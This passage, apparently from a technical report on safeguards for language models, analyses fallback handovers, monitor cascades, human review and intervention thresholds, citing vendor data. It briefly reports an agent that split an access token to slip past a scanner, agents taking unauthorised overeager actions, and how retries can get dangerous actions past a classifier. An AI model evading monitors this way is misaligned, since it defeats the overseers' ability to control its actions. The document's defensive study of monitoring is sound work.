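Either kind of fallback may fail to answer, and neither is verified like the baseline controller in a Simplex system. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may block the request too. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A system that hands over to another model therefore still needs a last resort that doesn't depend on a model, such as a pre-approved fixed message.

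### When both models fail together

A fallback's average error rate can be a poor guide to how well it handles flagged requests, because the requests that defeat one model often defeat another. Let p₁ be the main model's error rate, p₂ the fallback's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Both models fail on a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

of requests. Suppose the main model gets 10% of requests wrong and the fallback gets 15% wrong.

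| Correlation | Main model's wrong answers that the fallback also gets wrong | Main model's right answers that the fallback gets wrong | Precision needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 12% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 9% | 22% |

The last column gives the share of flags that must be correct for handovers to fix more answers than they spoil. It assumes that the error rates in the two middle columns also hold for flagged requests. At a correlation of 0.5, the fallback repairs only 31% of the main model's errors. A monitor with 8% precision, like the one in the earlier example, would then make the answers worse on balance. The calculation differs for misuse, because preventing one catastrophe may justify many weaker answers.

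Shared training data is one cause of correlated errors. Two models from the same company often learn from overlapping data, so both may have learned the same wrong dose. A model from another company may share fewer of these errors, but it was probably trained on much of the same public text. In Iyengar's mathematics data, described earlier, two models did poorly on many of the same problems.

The models also share a context. A handover that copies the whole context copies whatever caused the flag, so if an agent has read a file containing a false statement or a malicious instruction, the fallback will usually read it too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* notes that its classifiers review everything the model reads, including search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

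A handover can fail in two ways when the same monitor checks both models. If the monitor misses the main model's error, no handover takes place. If it also checks the fallback's answer, it may miss the same kind of error again. A probe trained on one model's hidden states generally won't work on another's, so to check both models the designer has to train a second probe or use a classifier that reads text.

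The designer can measure these effects by running both models on the same flagged requests and counting how often both fail. Testing the fallback on ordinary requests would not reveal these shared failures.

### How Anthropic's models hand over

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models and recent Opus models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as the current Fable version's fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5 as its fallback for biology. The table shows where flagged requests go in each risk area. The last two entries for Fable apply to versions 5 and 5.1.

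| Area of risk | From Fable | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology that could serve good or harmful ends | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Development of frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No such classifier |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | May fall back in the apps; no default fallback for developers | Blocked | Blocked |

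The rules depend on how capable each model is. Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research tasks, so Anthropic gives it no fallback and biology safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology and has a fallback.

In Anthropic's apps, switching is on by default. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. For users who turn switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to another model.

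Developers using Anthropic's API have to request the fallback. Otherwise, a flagged request returns a response marked as a refusal, usually with the area of risk. Developers who request the fallback can accept Anthropic's recommended model for each area or name up to three models to try in order. The setting applies to a single request, so an agent that calls other agents has to set it for each of them, and only the agent whose request is flagged changes model. The API returns a refusal as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the two counts diverge.

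If the first model's unfinished answer was streaming, the user keeps the text already shown and the fallback model continues from it. The fallback doesn't receive any unfinished tool call or the first model's private reasoning from that answer. If the answer wasn't streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the fallback starts again.

Continuing from partial text is risky when the flag concerns a factual error. A fallback model that received "take 15 mg once a" might complete it with "day". The system should first delete the suspect sentence if it is still in the hold-back buffer. For an agent, the loss of the first model's reasoning can be a bigger problem, because the fallback has a record of the first model's actions but may not be able to infer the reasons for them.

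Anthropic has also changed how it signals a switch to developers. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026) explained that if a classifier blocked a streamed request before any text appeared, nothing in the stream marked the change of model, so developers had to check the usage record at the end. The stream now names the fallback model at the start and includes a marker for the switch. Later answers in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback without a marker, so the usage record is still the most reliable check.

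### OpenAI's rerouting in Codex

OpenAI used handovers in Codex, its coding agent, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor in which a fast classifier selects content about cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model then judges how dangerous it is. OpenAI used the results partly to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

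On deliberately difficult test examples, the second stage caught 77.8% of risky user prompts and 88.8% of risky answers. Its precision was only 37.1% on prompts and 24.1% on answers, so most of its flags were false. The figures would differ on ordinary traffic, but security professionals are likely to write many borderline requests like these. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that the monitors may affect legitimate security work, and describes a programme in which users can verify their identity to keep access.

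Some users discovered the rerouting themselves. In a post titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber wrote that Codex had become slower and felt different while they were working on 12 February. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. One log isn't enough to show why the model changed, but a forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes a statement confirming that users were being rerouted. According to the statement, users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity, and notifications about rerouting would be added.

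With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced a slower additional check and, in some cases, an option to retry on a faster, less capable model. Users decide whether to switch, and OpenAI states that this control will not switch models without telling them. For the specialised models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber in the API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* instead describes error messages and temporary loss of access. If a customer's software doesn't identify its end users separately, suspicious activity by one of them can cause the whole organisation to lose access. Developers who want another model to answer have to arrange that themselves.

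### Fable 5's invisible safeguards

Anthropic also faced complaints about hidden interventions, but most of Fable 5's safeguards were visible from the start. In the launch announcement of 9 June 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). It promised to tell users whenever this happened.

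Fable 5's invisible safeguards covered the development of frontier language models, as Anthropic's developer account confirmed on 11 June in a statement reproduced in frb1's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, they altered the prompt, steered the model's hidden states or adjusted a small part of its weights to make Fable less useful for this work. They didn't hand the request to another model, so users received a deliberately weakened answer from the model they had chosen.

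Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 and began giving API users a reason for each refusal. It explained that visible safeguards take more work to make robust because people can probe them. Invisible ones could target requests more narrowly, so Anthropic could release quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called that choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests at first.

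The argument for secrecy depends on users trying to get around the safeguard. It doesn't apply to a patient asking about methotrexate, who has no reason to want a wrong dose. Hiding the switch would only make it harder for that patient to judge how much to trust the answer.

### What handovers cost

In its early data, Anthropic found fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but biologists encountered them far more often because almost every biology question triggered one. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should flag and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Everyday health questions became much less likely to trigger a fallback, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

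A classifier can produce fewer fallbacks by raising fewer false alarms or by missing more dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate. The 85% figure is therefore good evidence of less inconvenience but little evidence about safety. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the new classifier in another update flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which made it less convenient.

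*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports independent tests from June 2026 that show how much a handover can raise a model's score compared with a refusal. The testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions, and once with every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | With Opus 4.8 as fallback | Refusals counted as failures |
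|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index, a range of economically useful tasks | 75.14% | 74.92% |

The gap of almost 38 percentage points on the science questions comes from correct answers by Opus 4.8. The overall index barely changed, so an average over many subjects can hide a severe loss in one of them.

The performance lost by switching to a weaker model is harder to measure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where its safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks were mainly scientific and may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the 5.2-point difference doesn't measure the effect of switching. The reported figures are also inconsistent, because diverting about 35% of tasks would give a combined score of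 21.0%, not the reported 22.0%. A fair comparison would run the same tasks with the safeguards on and off.

Silent or poorly marked switches make such tests difficult. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry, so testers who looked only at the answers could have credited Fable with work done by Opus. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that the institute's testing software now records which model produced each answer.

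Switching also costs money and adds delay. Each model needs its own cached keys and values, so the fallback has to process the whole conversation. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues put the usual price of writing text to this cache at 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, and the price of reading it back at a tenth of the normal input price. Without a discount, the fallback's processing of the earlier conversation therefore cost at least 12.5 times as much as if that model had been answering all along. Anthropic refunds the difference for most of its models. The user also waits for the first model's failed attempt before the fallback begins.

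### When to return control

*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, explains that early Simplex systems used latching: after a dangerous command, the advanced controller stayed off until someone re-enabled it manually. Latching prevents chattering, but it prolongs the effect of each false alarm. Suppose a monitor falsely flags each turn of a 50-turn conversation with 1% probability, independently. If the fallback answers only the flagged turns, it handles 1% of turns on average. If it takes over at the first flag and stays in charge for the rest of the conversation, it handles about 22% on average.

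Neural Simplex returns control automatically, using one of two rules.

- Simulate the main controller for the next T steps, and return control if it would not trigger another switch in that time.
- Return control once the machine is a set distance away from the states that trigger a switch.

Both rules require more than the absence of immediate danger. In one experiment, a small rover drove around obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At top speed it needed 0.2 m to brake, and the designers added 0.2 m for safety and 0.01 m for gaps between its sensors. The fallback therefore took over when the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 m. The main controller returned only when every obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. The rover could cover the extra 0.4 m in five control steps, so the main controller couldn't trigger another switch immediately after returning.

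A language-model system can use one threshold for handing control to a fallback model and a lower one for returning it to the main model. Suppose a monitor's scores at successive steps are 0.75, 0.82, 0.78, 0.81, 0.77, 0.83 and 0.79. With a single threshold of 0.8, control switches six times. If the fallback takes over at 0.8 but the main model returns only when the score falls below 0.5, control switches once.

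A minimum dwell time is another way to limit chattering. If the fallback must keep control for at least ten steps each time, it can take over at most ten times in a 100-step task. The minimum should apply only to the fallback, because requiring the main model to keep control for ten steps would prevent the system from responding to a new flag during those steps.

Phan and colleagues also used the time the fallback was in control to improve the main controller, a neural network. The network kept generating commands that the rover didn't execute, and further training penalised the dangerous ones. In 1,000 test runs without the fallback, the original network generated a dangerous command in 100 runs and the retrained one in 8. The share of runs that reached the target rose from 86.5% to 97%.

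A deployed language model usually doesn't learn during a conversation, so the main model returns with the same weaknesses it had before. Low monitor scores on the fallback model's text don't show that the main model is safe to bring back, because a different model wrote that text. The system can instead have the main model write several continuations that the user doesn't see, and check those. If none of 20 independent continuations is flagged, the main model's flag rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, and the monitor may have missed some bad continuations.

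This uncertainty matters more here than in Neural Simplex. Phan and colleagues could choose any return rule without affecting safety, because their decision module reliably checked every later command. When the monitor is fallible, each return to the main model adds a risk that it will produce a bad continuation the monitor misses.

### Why flagged text keeps the danger in place

A flagged message stays in the conversation until someone removes it, so waiting for more turns before switching back to the original model may change nothing. After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user selects the original one again. Anthropic warns that switching back may cause another fallback while the original request is still in the conversation, and suggests editing the message first.

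The API has a temporary latch. For about an hour, Anthropic sends later requests that include the fallback setting directly to the model that answered before, which avoids paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably block again. But the main model may return at any time, so developers' software has to be ready for another refusal. Anthropic advises developers who write their own retry code to keep using the fallback for the rest of the conversation.

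OpenAI uses something closer to a dwell time for the additional checks it applies to whole accounts. The checks end after a period without enough risky activity, and new activity can extend that period. A timer suits a pattern of behaviour because the pattern can change over time. For a single flagged message, it is better to return control once the message has been removed or corrected.

Removing the flagged message works only if the system also removes its effects. The fallback model's summary may repeat the false statement that caused the flag, and an agent may have saved that statement in a file. Returning control to the original model is often safest at the start of a new task, with a fresh context that contains only checked information.

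### A handover procedure

1. Stop the main model, hold its unexecuted commands and confirm that its background processes have stopped.
2. Choose the fallback by the kind of flag. Use a less capable model for suspected misuse and a more accurate one for a suspected error. If neither is suitable, abstain or escalate.
3. Confirm that the fallback is available and can finish within the time left. Otherwise, use the fixed message or safe stopping state prepared for this case.
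4. Build a new context from the user's request, the completed actions and the facts that software has confirmed. Leave out the suspect text and unfinished commands, and mark any source that may have caused the flag.
5. Give the fallback only the permissions it needs to make the situation safe. Add others after checking its plan.
6. Check the fallback's output with a monitor tested on that model, preferably one that makes different mistakes from the first monitor.
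7. Tell the user which model is answering, why the system switched and what the fallback may do less well. Record the same information in the log.
8. Keep the fallback in control until the minimum dwell time has passed, the cause of the flag is gone and the main model's private continuations score below the return threshold.
9. If the main model triggers another handover on the same task, latch the fallback until a person re-enables the main model.

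In the address migration described earlier, the fallback model would receive information about which steps are complete and which addresses each table holds, but not the flagged copying script. At first it could only read both tables and propose a repair. The system would let it write after checking the proposed repair. The main model could resume the migration once the shop was working normally and someone had replaced the script.

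## Escalating to a slower check or a person

An escalation gets a second opinion on the flag and, unlike a handover, doesn't change which model does the work. A stronger monitor may respond within a second, while a person may take minutes or never reply. The system has to hold the text or command in the meantime, so the second opinion must arrive within the lead time or the delay the buffer provides.

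Automatic checks usually form a cascade. A cheap monitor, often a probe, examines everything, and a more expensive monitor examines only what the first one flags. The system blocks a continuation only if both flag it. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

### How errors combine in a cascade

Let m₁ and f₁ be the first monitor's miss and false-alarm rates, and m₂ and f₂ the second's. If their errors are independent, the cascade's rates are

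miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

false-alarm rate = f₁f₂.

Suppose a probe misses 5% of bad continuations and flags 5% of harmless ones, while the second monitor misses 5% and flags 2%. The cascade misses 9.75% and flags 0.1% of harmless continuations. It misses more than either monitor alone because a bad continuation gets through if either fails to flag it, but it raises one-fiftieth as many false alarms as the probe. Designers therefore set the probe's threshold low and rely on the second monitor to clear its false alarms.

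Two monitors often make the same mistakes. Let ρ_b be the correlation between their misses on bad continuations, and ρ_h the correlation between their false alarms on harmless ones. The rates become

miss rate = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ − ρ_b√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

false-alarm rate = f₁f₂ + ρ_h√[f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)].

The table applies these formulas to a million requests, one in 10,000 of them bad, with the same correlation for both kinds of error.

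| Correlation | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Flags per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.75% | 0.10% | 1,090 |
| 0.25 | 8.6% | 0.86% | 8,700 |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 1.6% | 16,300 |

Correlation between the two monitors lowers the miss rate slightly because their misses overlap, but the cascade always misses at least as many cases as the worse monitor. Correlation has a much larger effect on false alarms. At a correlation of 0.25, the second monitor repeats 17% of the probe's false alarms instead of 2%. A designer should measure the second monitor on harmless cases that the first one flags, because its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic may be far lower than its rate on those cases.

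Measurements from a coding agent show the same tradeoff, with fewer false alarms but more misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews an agent's riskier commands before they run. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a command, the same model reads the same input again and reasons before deciding.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
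|---|---|---|
| Harmless commands blocked (10,000 real commands) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but it let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

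### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons show how much a probe can save. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs.

| Design | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Real traffic refused |
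|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the third design, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula therefore puts total compute at 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 of the larger classifier's, with the small classifier accounting for 77% of that. Using a probe instead, which needs almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, lowers the total to about 0.055. This drop accounts for the measured eightfold saving.

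The probe reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout generation. When its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Keeping the probe's score is useful because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On attempts to get around the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

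Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, or roughly one in 110 of those the probe escalated. Some of those refused requests may have been harmful, so 0.05% isn't a false-alarm rate.

The evidence on compute use is strong, but the evidence that the probe made the system harder to defeat is weak. Hired testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe, compared with five in 569,000 on the third design. If the two designs were equally strong, the system with the probe would still do at least this well about half the time.

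### Google's probes for Gemini

Google's cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Kramár and colleagues tested it on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These are some of the error rates for their chosen probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

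| Kind of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The probe and Flash were each better at some kinds of case, so combining them could improve on both. With Flash deciding about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either component alone. Beating Flash cost an estimated one-fiftieth, roughly, of what it cost to run Flash on every case. Escalating more than the best share made results worse, because Flash then overruled the probe on cases the probe had judged correctly. However, the error bars are wide, and most of the settings compared can't be reliably ranked. The saving also depends on the task. *Detecting High-Stakes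 Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a probe used as a first filter typically matches a larger monitor's performance at a half to a third of the cost.

### When the second monitor repeats the first one's mistakes

A more expensive monitor doesn't always improve accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied cascades that grade text against written criteria. The first stage was one of two fast classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer, and the second was a language model that cost 16 to 357 times as much. On one classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

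The cascades saved money but were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. These figures may not apply to harm detection, which differs from grading essays and chatbot replies, but the test is easy to repeat on any pair of monitors.

A second monitor from another company may still make many of the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies models as judges, finds about as much correlation between models from different providers as between models from the same provider. A monitor that uses different information, such as hidden states or a database lookup, may be a better complement.

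Another option is a panel of models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, had such panels review proposed changes to cloud systems, and some roles could veto a change. Panels approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single reviewing model. The median review took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. The safety results leave out ambiguous scenarios, which a designer would most want to escalate.

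### OpenAI's additional safety checks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes escalating to a slower check while an answer is streaming. Classifiers read the model's hidden states for signs that it may be about to write something harmful. If they find any, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes the stream or blocks the answer. A false alarm therefore delays the answer instead of blocking it.

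When OpenAI introduced these checks for GPT-5.6, Codex told users that a request "requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time". Users who chose to retry instead of waiting got GPT-5.6 Luna, which doesn't use these checks. A later version of OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions the retry option. Neither version gives the length of the delay, which users would need to know to choose well between waiting and retrying.

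An account that has recently sent many requests that look risky can have everything it sends to certain models checked, even requests unrelated to biology or security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also warns that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time.

OpenAI added a monitor that checks agents for actions the user didn't authorise. It runs alongside the agent instead of holding each command for review, so harm can occur before it intervenes. When it pauses a task, some users can read an explanation, review the agent's actions and decide whether to resume. Tasks run through the API can't resume once the monitor stops them.

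### How many flags can people review?

A person is also a monitor, with a delay, an error rate and a limited capacity. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and, as before, one request in 10,000 is bad and the automatic checks have a 10% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The checks would raise about 1,090 flags a day, 90 of them correct and about 1,000 false. At three minutes per flag, reviewing them would take 54 hours. If the two monitors' false alarms had a correlation of 0.25, as in the earlier table, it would take about 436 hours.

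There must be more staff than the average workload requires, because flags arrive at irregular intervals, one every 79 seconds on average. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait, assuming that flags arrive at random around the clock and that review times vary widely around three minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 2 | The queue keeps growing |
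| 3 | 2.4 minutes |
| 4 | 26 seconds |
| 5 | 6 seconds |

Keeping four reviewers on duty takes 96 hours of staff time a day to do 54 hours of work. Even then, if traffic doubled for four hours, about 43 flags would be waiting at the end and a new one would wait about half an hour. A chatbot user won't wait that long, though the delay might be acceptable for an agent's overnight task.

Reviewers can't reduce the miss rate, because they never see the bad requests the monitors missed. If the system would otherwise block every flagged request, reviewers can only release requests, some of them by mistake. Reviewers who missed 10% of the flagged bad requests would release 9 a day while restoring at most 1,000 harmless ones. Review is then worthwhile only if releasing a bad request does less than about 111 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

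### Fatigue, complacency and takeover time

People's error rates also change as they work with a system. They tend to respond less to alarms after many false ones (alarm fatigue) and to stop checking a system because it usually works (automation complacency). The pilot's warning about Auto GCAS, described earlier, suggests that even one false alarm can make users lose trust in a system.

A person who has to take control also needs time to notice the alarm, understand the situation and act. Auto GCAS avoids this delay by acting without waiting for the pilot. A driver who needs five seconds to take over from an automated car travelling at 20 m/s covers 100 m before braking begins. A person taking over from an agent also has to read what it has already done, which may cover hours of work.

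The most direct evidence on approval habits comes from Claude Code, which used to ask users to approve commands by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. To test whether people paid attention to the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

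| | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, but the drop is what alarm fatigue would produce.

The testers also added little to the classifier, catching only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier flagged would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

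The experiment probably underestimates how carefully people protect their own work. The testers used an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not what for. Anthropic designed the study and sells the product, and these results don't include how often the classifier blocked safe commands. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% on clearly dangerous commands is strong evidence against relying on frequent approval requests.

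When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try a safer approach. Auto mode asks the user to decide only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 500 checked calls would be falsely blocked about twice and would almost never reach either limit by chance.

An agent can get a dangerous action past the classifier before it reaches the three-block limit. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes three in a row has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. For irreversible actions, a designer could escalate after the first block.

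### What an escalation must contain

A reviewer who sees only "Allow this command?" has too little information to judge the request well. Suppose an agent has finished moving a shop's addresses to a new table and is about to delete the old one. A useful escalation would contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Delete the old address table, which holds 48,210 addresses |
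| Reason for the flag | The new table holds 200 fewer addresses |
| What is reversible | The deletion is permanent, and the latest backup is three days old |
| Deadline | 17:50, because tonight's backup needs the disk space at 18:00 |
| If nobody replies | Keep the table and send the backup to another disk, which takes ten minutes |

The escalation should also quote the user's instruction beside the exact command, so that the reviewer can more easily spot when the user hasn't agreed to the command. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

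The agent's own explanation calls for more caution. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A confident explanation could mislead a person too, so the escalation should begin with facts that software has confirmed.

Sometimes the reviewer needs the history as well as the latest command. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that split an access token in two after a scanner had blocked it, then rejoined the pieces when the program ran. In such a case, each step can look acceptable even though the sequence does something the user would have refused. OpenAI's monitor therefore examines the whole session, and the user can inspect the session before deciding whether to continue.

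### When nobody replies

The deadline has to leave enough time for the default action, as the ten minutes before 18:00 do in the example. The default depends on whether waiting is safe. For sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed when review is unavailable", meaning the action doesn't go ahead. Claude Code ends the process if an agent reaches its limit on blocked actions while running without a user to ask.

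OpenAI applies a similar rule to its own research, as described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Classifiers read the model's hidden states at every token and escalate concerns to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity could therefore continue for about an hour after a concern is detected. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

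Pausing is the wrong default when delay does harm. For the methotrexate patient with mouth sores, sending the pre-approved emergency message is a better default because it helps the patient even if no pharmacist replies.

### Is human review worth it?

Human review is hardest to justify when the volume is high and each decision looks routine. Reviewers tire, the queue delays harmless work, and a person who approves almost everything can make an unsafe system appear supervised. He and Yu make the same argument about cloud operations, though they don't measure reviewers' performance. In the Claude Code study, a classifier would have stopped many more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

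Human review is useful because people have information and authority that the monitors lack. A database engineer can find out why 200 addresses are missing, and a customer can say whether they meant to cancel a flight. People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown but only 3% of individual commands. Some of those users may have changed their minds about what they wanted rather than had a safety concern, but the rejections show that users don't approve everything automatically. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

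Reviewers can also help measure how much misbehaviour a monitor misses if they examine a sample of unflagged cases, which reviewing more flags would not do. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how much its monitoring of internal agents misses in real use.

A service facing 54 hours of review a day could use a slower automatic check to settle most flags and send people only those that involve irreversible actions or questions about what the user wants. If that left 40 cases a day, two reviewers could divide them, spend 15 minutes on each, and still have several hours for unflagged samples. The service should occasionally insert harmless test cases that look dangerous, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewers catch.

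## Setting thresholds and ordering the interventions

A system that can resample, hand over, abstain or ask a person needs a rule for choosing among these actions after a flag. The rule compares the expected loss from each action, given how likely the continuation is to be bad.

### When an intervention is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the continuation is bad and H the harm it would do. An intervention averts a share e of that harm. If the continuation was harmless, the intervention costs B, perhaps because the user loses a good answer. The average costs are

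continue: pH

intervene: p(1 − e)H + (1 − p)B.

Intervening is cheaper when peH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p > B / (B + eH).

Waiting time and computing power cost something whether or not the continuation was bad. If D is that cost, the rule becomes

p > (B + D) / (B + eH).

Chow's rule for abstaining is the case where H = 1, e = 1, B = 0 and D = c.

*Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) uses the same quantities to decide when staff should step into a business process. In its card fraud example, H is the money the bank would have to refund, and e is the share of it that blocking the card would save. D is the cost of sending a new card, and B is the expected loss from customers who leave because the bank blocked their card by mistake.

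Some interventions turn good answers into bad ones. If this happens to a share d of harmless answers, B has to include dH. When dH is the only part of B, H cancels out and the rule becomes p > d / (d + e), which is the break-even formula from the agent experiments. Higher stakes then don't lower the threshold. For example, an intervention that corrects 70% of bad answers and makes 1% of good ones bad needs p above 1.4%.

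### Choosing among three interventions

Suppose a bad answer does 1,000 times as much harm as one needless resample, so H = 1,000. Resampling averts 70% of the harm from a bad answer and adds 1 unit of harm if the answer was harmless. The corresponding figures are 90% and 3 units for handing over, and 100% and 10 units for abstaining. The table gives the average harm from each choice at four values of p.

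| p | Continue | Resample | Hand over | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 3% | 30.0 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| 20% | 200.0 | 60.8 | 22.4 | 8.0 |

The cheapest choice changes from a weaker intervention (1) to a stronger one (2) at

p = (B₂ − B₁) / [(B₂ − B₁) + (e₂ − e₁)H].

The system should therefore continue below p = 0.0014, resample between 0.0014 and 0.0099, hand over between 0.0099 and 0.065, and abstain above that. Abstaining is already better than continuing at 0.0099, but handing over has a lower expected loss than abstaining until 0.065. A designer who compared each intervention only with continuing would make the system abstain too often.

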